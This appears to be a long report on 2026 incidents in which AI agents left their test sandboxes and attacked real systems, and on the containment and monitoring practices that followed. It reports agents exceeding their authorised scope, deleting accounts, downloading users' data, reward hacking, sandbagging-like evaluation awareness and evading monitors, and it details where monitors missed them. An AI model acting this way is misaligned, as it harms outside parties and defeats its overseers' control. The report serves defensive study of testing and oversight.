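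Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution in its change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training, and how one baited scenario related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model trained on situations resembling a test can pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. Testing by outsiders with an unfamiliar scenario is a useful check on that, and in Astra's case it found what OpenAI's headline figure had not shown.

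### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic audited its models' behaviour before the incidents too, but admits that the audits gave it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope. An agent that can solve the task has little reason to go out of scope, and an attack on plainly fake surroundings is weak evidence of what the agent would do to a real company.

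Test length probably mattered as well. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on the malicious package, at around action 70, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero for much of the remaining run. A test that ended after a hundred actions would have missed the drop to near zero. Anthropic is now adding test runs of thousands of turns, along with impossible tasks and settings with several agents.

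In the audits before its release, Mythos 5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic later ran a more specific test, using 12 scenarios written to provoke biased reasoning. It ran each scenario five times and had an AI grader score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 scored worse than Mythos Preview, averaging about 4 compared with about 2.4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged under 2.

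So a test can detect this fault if its designers know what to look for, but Anthropic wrote these scenarios only after the fault had done damage. AISI likewise found information from past incidents valuable in designing its Astra test, but it describes how to detect failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open technical question.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In that case, a low rate of overstepping may show only that the model recognised the test.

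In Anthropic's replication, the effect seems to have been reversed. In every run with a severe action, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic says its auditor may have revealed the simulation, for example through messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them.

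A model that attacks only systems it identifies as fake would be fairly safe if it could reliably recognise real ones. The 2026 incidents show that Mythos 5, at least, can't be trusted to do so. A rate measured in simulation may be too high or too low, because a model that detects the simulation may misbehave more or less than it would on real systems. Nobody can yet say which applies to a given model. In AISI's July test on the live internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 82% in Anthropic's simulation. The tasks and definitions differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of simulation, but it does show that a rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

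More convincing simulations will help only up to a point. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is useful, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. A model's answers can also depend on their intended audience. When Anthropic presented a follow-up question to Mythos 5 as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

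METR raised this problem before anyone knew of the incidents. In early 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

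The suspicion was justified, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into an outsider's machine in January, though nobody discovered this until August. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, too late to inform the decision to release.

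Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing systems of several agents instead of single models adds many more sources of variation to the results. For now, tests for overstepping are better for comparing models under identical conditions than for predicting how often any of them will cause trouble.

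### Testing during training

Some of the behaviour these tests are meant to detect probably begins in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. In a badly built environment, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that such defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Developers can therefore test the environments as well as the models.

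In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits, a small setback compared with withdrawing a finished model.

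By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer than necessary.

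To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

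Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The deliberately mistrained model, a variant of Opus 4.8, carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. This is good evidence that exploitable training environments can cause such behaviour, because the comparison includes the same model with and without the bad training. The experiment does not show how much harm a smaller share of exploitable environments does in an otherwise sound training mixture. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the findings may not carry over to real systems.

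The link to the Mythos 5 incident is weaker. In the training of five recent models, Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of practice episodes, but the share did not grow during training, so the training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic found no single root cause. A partial remedy is more practice on impossible tasks like those Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training. When Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, including such tasks, its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

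OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs continue. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer would have to explain why its evidence is good enough to proceed, not just list test scores.

The easiest safety case to make is that the model lacks the ability to do serious damage. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking, but the argument no longer works for the strongest models. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, its hardest practice network, in every run they completed. The developer of such a model would have to argue that it will not misuse its abilities, or that containment would hold if it did. The first argument depends on behavioural tests, whose results are hard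 to apply to real systems. A safety case for a training run would therefore probably have to rely mostly on containment and monitoring.

### A test that stopped a release

Behavioural tests have stopped at least one planned release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the release in late September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico links the decision to the concern that existing safeguards might not contain such behaviour in future models.

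The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay because of how a model behaves, even when customers want its abilities. But OpenAI ran the test and made the decision itself. It had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, although the model had completed simulated supply-chain attacks in more than a quarter of runs in AISI's pre-release test. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell why one model passed and the other failed.

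By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks before AISI's December report, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the public version had stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests than the version AISI tested. Those protections limit what users can get from the model, but they do not show whether the underlying model had learned to stay in scope.

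### How long testing should take

Irregular typically gets 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, and a single attempt by an agent can now take much of that time. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can still fit in many attempts by running them in parallel, but they have little time to read the transcripts, find a fault in the test, fix it and start again.

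Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 150 runs would cost about $25,000. Someone would also have to check about 2,300 hours of agent activity for cheating, which AISI reported in July that it had found in all of its tests of hacking ability. AISI and Irregular have also found that evaluators need to allow a lot of computing per run to see what recent models can do, so cutting runs short to meet a deadline can make a model look weaker than it is.

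Even carefully prepared tests can still have faults. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A mistake in the router's settings still let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A contractor with two or three days for a whole round of testing is much less likely to notice such a fault before the results are due.

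Customers add to the pressure on testing time. The US Defense Department's AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that rushing evaluation to meet that deadline is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then bypass it.

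Longer testing also has drawbacks. A delay keeps a useful model from everyone, including defenders who would use it to find flaws in their own systems. More runs without safeguards give an agent more chances to escape. Tests can also become outdated quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. Extra weeks spent on an outdated test would add little.

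Longer testing is therefore most valuable when it gives people time to examine results and repeat faulty tests. Outside testers could gain some of this time by starting earlier. Developers already test snapshots of a model during training, and they could share those snapshots with outside testers, so that the last few days before release serve mainly to confirm earlier findings. Software can also save time. AISI has released one tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts of a long transcript to read closely.

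## Containment rules for outside testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models. By 31 August it had let them resume under a set of practices it asked every tester involved to commit to. The company admitted that until then it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring hardening its own security, but that work had not covered evaluations, especially those run in outsiders' environments.

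### Whom the August practices bind

The practices are meant for organisations that test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. They apply in full when one of these organisations runs hacking-related evaluations with its own sandbox, agents or harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Anthropic says it also follows them in its own tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes them as a requirement. Anthropic's wording is softer, and the company did not name the organisations that had agreed to them.

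The practices don't cover customers who use released models with safeguards. They also don't cover partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards, for work other than evaluations. Anthropic promised companion practices for these partners "soon", but it is unclear whether the company has published any. This gap is serious because an agent that exceeds its limits while defending a client's network can do as much damage as one that does so during a test.

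Anthropic's terms do not cover tests of other companies' models, including those Irregular runs for OpenAI, Google and Meta, although a contractor that isolates its machines for one customer has little reason to undo that for the next. The practices also do not cover training runs, so they would not have affected the OpenAI agents that wrote to public wikis. It is unclear whether they cover biology tests, because Anthropic wrote them with hacking in mind.

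### Closing the network

By default, the test environment should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. That connection is needed because the model usually runs on the developer's servers. The API keys, which authorise requests to the model, should stay outside the environment, because an agent that found one could start further copies of the model that nobody was recording. A small relay program outside the environment can add the key to each request so that the agent never sees it.

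Isolation of this kind would have prevented the Irregular break-ins. It would also have prevented the British break-in if AISI had accepted the default instead of deliberately allowing internet access.

Whether the rule would have removed the flaw in the Hugging Face case depends on how strictly a tester reads it. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the outside, but they could reach a server that fetched outside software for the test machines, which SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls a package-registry proxy. A strict reading would have required OpenAI to remove that server and copy the packages in beforehand. A looser reading would count the server as part of the sealed environment and leave its flaw in place.

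A rule against internet access would have achieved little by itself at Irregular, because Anthropic already believed the tests were offline. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem the same day. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A short script on each machine could do this by trying to reach several outside addresses and cancelling the evaluation if any of them answered. This check would have stopped the Irregular runs, but not the other two cases, where the network was set up as its operators intended.

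SC Media's columnist would also have testers record the configuration used for each run. If a tester discovers a faulty setting three months later, the customer needs to know which runs it affected. Anthropic's practices require the check but not a record of its result. Such records might have narrowed Anthropic's search in July.

There is some evidence that a well-built sandbox can contain a model. Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. The monitors found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none of these led to a break-in to outside systems. However, Anthropic conducted this review itself, and an earlier automated search of its transcripts missed an incident.

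### Letting the model attack the sandbox first

Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first reads the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Of these practices, a supervised trial best fits the Hugging Face case. The flaw in OpenAI's environment was unknown, so no checklist of known faults would have included it, but the models were able to find it. A supervised trial might have uncovered it first.

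Containing a model once is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure, because the model takes different routes on different attempts. If it escapes in a share *q* of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one escape in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For a sandbox that fails 5% of the time, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and 60 attempts have about a 95% chance. This is why Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length before evaluations with hundreds or thousands of runs.

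The trial should also have caught Irregular's open connection, provided the tester set it up properly. If the tester disconnects the whole system from the internet, the trial can't reveal that the sandbox would have let the model out. A second sandbox around the first can block the traffic and record that it got past the first. The trial would have made no difference in the British case, since AISI's agents had permission to be online.

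### Solvable tasks and clear instructions

Testers should also confirm that a task can be solved in principle because, according to Anthropic, agents tend to look elsewhere when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The designer can check that the task is solvable by following the intended route in the finished environment and retrieving the flag.

The check would have prevented fewer of these incidents than it seems. The target of Anthropic's internal research model was set to shut down after 24 hours, so a test on the first morning would have found it working. The early Opus 4.6 agent made its own task impossible by cutting off its target. To cover these cases, the target needs to stay available for the longest permitted run, and the agent needs a working way to give up. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were looking for the answers to their exercises, which models can do even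 when a task has a solution. AISI's account of the British case doesn't suggest that an impossible task caused it.

Taken literally, the rule also conflicts with Anthropic's own tests for overstepping, which deliberately use impossible tasks. Those tests are safe only because they use a simulated internet.

The last containment practice is to state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundaries lie, using instructions rather than claims about the environment. The prompt can say "You should not access the internet" but not "You do not have internet access." If the sandbox fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and can mislead the agent, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

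Clear instructions would probably have prevented the four runs against the company with the shared name, since an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 every time in Anthropic's later replays. They are much less effective against Mythos 5, which often continued within a few turns of a reminder. They probably would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since those agents had already broken through a barrier to get out. They might have reduced the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test, but when AISI later limited a simulated task to local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked an outside target.

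*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance dated 12 November, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### What Irregular changed

Irregular's corrective measures overlap only partly with Anthropic's practices. The contractor disabled the affected exercise, reviewed the logs and began setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with the customer. This would address a cause that Anthropic's practices do not address. Anthropic's prompts described an offline environment, but Irregular's machines were online, and nobody had compared the two.

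Anthropic's practices also don't include the recheck of invented names that Irregular plans to do before each run. An invented name that matches a real one does no harm in a sealed sandbox, but the check is essential whenever an exercise has internet access.

Details other than a company's name can also lead an agent outside the test. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the fictional company in the Mythos 5 incident had setup instructions that told employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The model created the package on the real registry. Testers therefore have to check the scenario for any web address, package or account that an outsider could own or an agent could register.

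Irregular promised an open white paper on running such evaluations securely, including standards for internet access. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one.

### The ten American practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is broader than Anthropic's list. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting, and most of the containment rules are in the first practice.

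| | Anthropic, August 2026 | US agencies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow them | Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | Any organisation that trains or evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision; possibly those that deploy them |
| Network | No access by default except to the model's API | A strict allowlist where possible, through a monitored gateway |
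| Machines | A hardened sandbox | Single-use infrastructure where possible; limited contact between agents |
| Before a run | Configuration check, supervised escape trial, proof that the task is solvable | Risk assessment acceptable to senior leaders; people and AI systems attack the controls first |
| Instructions | Scope in every prompt, worded as instructions | Scope, restrictions and rules of engagement |
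| After an incident | Nothing specified | Preserve evidence, rebuild, verify containment, notify those affected and the government |

An allowlist allows connections only to listed addresses. It is looser than Anthropic's default, and it can fail if a permitted site accepts posts or uploads. OpenAI's agents, for example, used public wikis as message boards. Sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway helps only if the monitor detects such misuse.

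Some of the American rules would limit the damage after one control fails. Under least privilege, an agent can access only the information, systems and tools its task requires. With single-use infrastructure, the tester builds fresh machines for each run and destroys them afterwards, so an agent can't leave a back door or a note for the next agent. Operators also need a quick way to block or terminate an agent. The Australian guidance adds that testers should practise emergency shutdowns, since an untested shutdown may not work when needed.

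Following the agencies' advice to expect agents to exploit flaws might have helped at OpenAI. If a second barrier had let the package server connect only to a few approved sources, taking over the server might not have been enough to reach Hugging Face.

Senior leaders should let a run start only if they are satisfied with its risks. According to National Law Review, one assessment may cover several runs. This saves work, but a configuration can change between runs. Anthropic's check before every evaluation would cover such changes.

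Using an AI system to attack one's own containment creates additional risks. The agencies, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, say operators should do this only where stray actions "could not result in harm to critical systems". Anthropic's second sandbox is also meant to prevent such harm.

The American practices are much stronger on recovery. According to National Law Review, operators should verify before a restart that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. The August practices include no such check, so a tester could comply with them after an incident without showing that the repair works.

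In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the NIST document is aimed at organisations that train or test agents, although the victims were doing neither. He is right about the audience, but under its eighth practice, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. That would have addressed one complaint about Google's handling of its three cases.

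### One exercise from design to sign-off

Suppose a small testing firm wants to know whether an unreleased model can steal data from a freight company. It invents a company called Larkmoor Freight and builds five virtual machines. The model starts on an employee's laptop and has to retrieve a flag from the invoice database. The firm plans 200 runs of up to 30 hours each.

The first problem arises during design, when a search finds a real haulier called Larkmoor and the firm chooses another name. The employee handbook also mentions a software package that doesn't exist on the public registry. The designer removes the reference because an agent could register the package itself.

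Next, an engineer closes the network and finds an API key in a settings file on the laptop. The key has to be moved to a relay outside the sandbox before the exercise can go ahead. The engineer then runs the connection check. Four machines can't reach the internet, as intended, but the database machine can, through a second network connection that someone had added for software updates. At Irregular, a check like this would have stopped the evaluation.

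Once the firm has removed that connection, the supervised trial begins, with 60 escape attempts planned inside a second sandbox. The model reads the configuration and finds nothing. On the 23rd attempt, it gets an internal package server to request an outside address. The outer sandbox blocks the request, and the supervisor stops the trial. The firm replaces the server with a folder of files, then repeats the connection check and the trial, because a repair can create a new opening.

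A colleague now follows the intended route and retrieves the flag, which shows that the task can be solved. The colleague also notices that the database machine switches off after 24 hours, but runs may last 30 hours. That would leave some agents without a target, so the firm extends the machine's running time.

The reviewer rejects the draft prompt's statement that the environment has no internet access. The new version lists the five machines, forbids the agent to touch anything else and tells it to stop and report if it can't finish within those limits. Anthropic's practices don't include the option to stop, but a similar instruction worked for the internal research model in Anthropic's replays. The firm gives the same scope to the real-time monitor that Anthropic also requires.

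Finally, a senior manager reviews the risk assessment and asks who can stop all 200 runs at night. Nobody knows. Under the American practices, that should be enough to withhold approval. The firm appoints someone to do it, rehearses a shutdown and records the approved configuration. It still has to repeat the connection check before each evaluation.

### Realism and isolation

Irregular defends internet access during testing by arguing, as AISI did for its July test, that real attackers have it, so a model tested offline may look weaker than it is. The developer may then release the model with inadequate safeguards.

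If an evaluation of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the declared scope, and access depends on that decision. But according to Irregular, existing monitors can't reliably tell legitimate attacks from stray ones, which occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If that is right, few testers could meet Anthropic's condition today, and approvals should be rare.

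The case for live internet access also seems weak for the main exercise in Irregular's account, in which the model helped a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. The real internet contains nothing true about that company, so searching it can only lead an agent to someone else. An agent may still need manuals or published attack code, but a tester can save copies of these inside the sandbox. Tests that involve a changing public website are harder to reproduce offline. Irregular gives no figures for how much isolation reduces realism. Running the same model on the same exercise with saved copies and then with a monitored connection would provide some.

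Testers can also make an approved connection less dangerous. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests service-aware proxies, which can examine what an agent asks an outside service to do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A tester could use one to let an agent read a website but not post to it. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports a suggestion to make it easy for outsiders to see where an agent's traffic comes from. If Irregular had labelled its traffic, PyPI or the affected security firm might have traced the malicious package within hours instead of months. Labelling makes a test slightly less realistic, but it helps protect outsiders who have not agreed to take part.

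The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tightened its own rules. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes stricter control of internet access, monitoring during runs, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. So AISI, which had made open internet access its standard practice, no longer thinks realism justifies it by default.

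### What small testers can afford

Large organisations found this work demanding. The AI Security Institute needed several teams and help from the NCSC, and took about two months to finish the first phase and resume most of its testing. Anthropic's security drive in the spring involved roughly 150 product engineers working on security, reliability and privacy, which is more people than METR and Apollo Research employ combined.

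The supervised escape trial is probably the hardest requirement for a small tester to meet, because it takes skilled staff, a second sandbox and many attempts. A tester with only a few days would have to shorten either the trial or the evaluation.

The other checks take much less effort. A connection test can run automatically, and better instructions take minutes to write. Testers need to prove that a task is solvable anyway, because failure at an impossible task doesn't measure a model's ability. They can also reuse one hardened sandbox for many exercises, which lets them finish most of the trial before they receive the model. They would still have to repeat part of it with each new model, since a stronger one may find a way out that earlier ones missed.

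Small testers could also work inside a sandbox the developer provides. This would presumably reduce their burden, because Anthropic's practices apply in full only to partners who use their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. But the developer could then see how the test works, and a fault in its sandbox would affect every tester using it. An independently controlled shared environment would avoid the first problem, though someone would have to pay for it.

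If the cost drives small testers out, there will be fewer independent tests. That would be a loss, but it is a poor reason to exempt small testers, because an open connection is just as dangerous to outsiders whatever the tester's size. It would be better for developers to pay for the extra work and give testers earlier access to their models.

### Conditions set by the company under test

A developer that writes the rules for its outside testers could use those rules to keep out a critic or delay an unwelcome result. Anthropic also caused part of the problem, because its prompts wrongly described the environments as offline, yet the August practices are addressed mainly to the testers.

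Most of the practices give Anthropic little influence over a test's findings. They restrict what an agent can reach, but don't cover which abilities a tester may measure or what it may publish. On 20 August, 11 days before Anthropic published its practices, the NCSC recommended denying network connections by default. Similar American and Australian guidance followed. A tester that objects to a developer's terms can therefore refer to public guidance with similar requirements.

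The exception for internet access is more troubling because it gives Anthropic a say in whether a tester can use the conditions that might make its model look most dangerous. The tester could reasonably ask for a written reason whenever Anthropic refuses, or for a government institute to decide when the two disagree.

Independent standards could take over more of this role. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit accreditation body, has launched a standard for companies that test the security of AI systems, which includes an independent assessment of their skills. The standard is meant to reassure buyers of such testing, so it may not cover the containment of an unreleased model. AISI said in October that it would work with industry and others on technical practices for frontier AI organisations.

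A developer's power over its testers comes mainly from controlling access to the model, and containment rules are a small part of it. Governments also influence that access. In September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI certain new models until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays this report from Politico, without confirmation from either company. If the report is accurate, AISI could have met every containment rule and still not been given those models to test.

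## Watching test runs and deployed agents as they act

Developers mostly apply containment rules before a run starts. Once an agent is acting, someone has to notice if it leaves its scope, and few people were watching for this before the 2026 incidents. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

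### From an agent's action to a person's decision

A monitor first needs a record of what the agent does. Anthropic asks outside testers to continuously monitor the model's written reasoning, its actions and its network traffic. The reasoning may explain why the agent is trying to reach an address, and the action is the command it issues. The traffic shows where data went, even if the sender is a program the agent started an hour earlier. OpenAI also uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word or part of a word. Small detectors read these continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of activity.

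The monitor also needs to be given the scope. In the freight-company exercise from the previous section, the testing firm would give it the addresses of the five machines, the rule against touching anything else, and the fact that stealing from the invoice database is the task. The monitor needs the addresses to distinguish the firm's database from a stranger's, and it would flag the attack the firm wants to see if it weren't told that the theft is the task. The monitor can be a fixed rule, such as stopping any run that contacts an unlisted address, or another AI model that reads and judges the run. A fixed rule is predictable and takes little compute, while a model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for but can be misled by the agent's explanations.

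Suppose the agent now writes a command to scan an outside address. The program that connects the model to its tools holds the command while the monitor checks it. The monitor flags it, so the program never runs it. Anthropic's live monitor, built after the July disclosures, then ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for unexpected internet access and aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The person has to work out whether the agent strayed, the sandbox has a hole or the monitor was wrong. A hole would affect every run in the same sandbox, so one alert may be a reason to stop all 200 runs.

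OpenAI's system relies more on people. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If a critical security boundary is at stake, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because an engineer who is still unsure has to pause the run.

But an agent can do a lot in an hour. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company, and deleted an account about 70 actions after that. If the agent worked at an even pace over a run of 10 to 34 hours, the download would have begun 7 to 25 minutes after the discovery, and the deletion would have come roughly half an hour to an hour and a half after the discovery. A response that took the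 full hour would have been too late to prevent the download and perhaps the deletion. Blocking the first command sent to the company would have prevented both.

Reviewing transcripts after a run comes too late to prevent harm, but it can cover far more runs and catch what a live monitor missed. Anthropic's wider search after its fourth incident covered about 481 million transcripts.

### Tests, training, employees and customers

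The same agent needs different monitoring depending on who is using it and the consequences of a false alarm. The table shows the arrangements the two companies described in August and September 2026.

| Setting | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Blocks a flagged action, ends the task, alerts a person | Alerts staff, who can pause the run |
| Training runs | A similar classifier in higher-risk environments | The same system as for tests |
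| Employees' agents | Mostly later review; a sandbox or a check on each action for the most autonomous uses | Live monitoring of all tool use by Astra models |
| Customers' agents | Classifiers against prohibited hacking; a check on each action in one mode of its coding agent, Claude Code | Live monitoring of tool use by GPT-6 Astra, which can pause or end a conversation |

In a test, a false stop costs one run, which the tester can repeat. In a customer's product, it interrupts somebody's work.

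If a monitor's interventions during training reduce the model's reward, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour it flags. Anthropic modified its training classifier so that it would not create that incentive. At the end of August, some of the company's high-risk training environments were still paused, awaiting a manual review or an updated classifier.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring training matters because the OpenAI agents that wrote to public wikis in May were in training.

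### Anthropic's trial on the incident transcripts

In September Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It tested the new live monitors, two systems it had built for other purposes, and its later review of transcripts. That review is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
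|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Released models' cyber classifiers | Blocked; over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked; over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked; over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Later review of transcripts | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

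Anthropic says the live monitors catch the behaviour "reliably" but gives no catch rate. It built them after the incidents to detect this kind of failure, so they should at least succeed on these transcripts.

The cyber classifiers would have ended every session within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described an attack. They would have ended a contained test just as quickly, so Anthropic also scored the actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the agent had reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. This supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its public models would have stopped the attacks. But testers can't use these classifiers to supervise a hacking test, because the classifiers would end it even if the agent stayed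 contained.

Auto mode checks each proposed action that the user has not explicitly allowed. If it denies one, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user. Anthropic restarted the agents from points where auto mode would have intervened. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic did not test enough to learn how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded. The internal research model rarely persisted after a denial, but auto mode seldom denied its actions, possibly because its attack resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed to permit.

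The later review, in which one AI model reads the transcript and a second stage filters its findings, had the most worrying result. Mythos 5 had written throughout its run that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewing model treated this as true. Flagging 1% of the nearly 1,900 actions would still produce about 19 flags, but Anthropic counts the incident as missed, which suggests that runs with a few flags are too common to act on. When Anthropic showed the reviewer only the instructions, actions and results, without the written reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%.

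Removing the reasoning from every review would have meant missing the incident in the internal research model's run. The reviewer flagged nothing in the actions or results, and noticed the incident only because the model recognised the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. On these figures, a developer that ran the review both with and without the reasoning, and investigated every alarm from either version, would have found all three incidents but also had more false alarms to deal with.

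The developer ran these tests itself, after the fact, on three incidents. The tests omit the fourth, which Anthropic had found only recently. A fixed transcript can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not what the agent would have done next, and the restarts only partly covered that. The trial also doesn't show how often the new live monitors would interrupt a harmless run.

### Why most alarms are false

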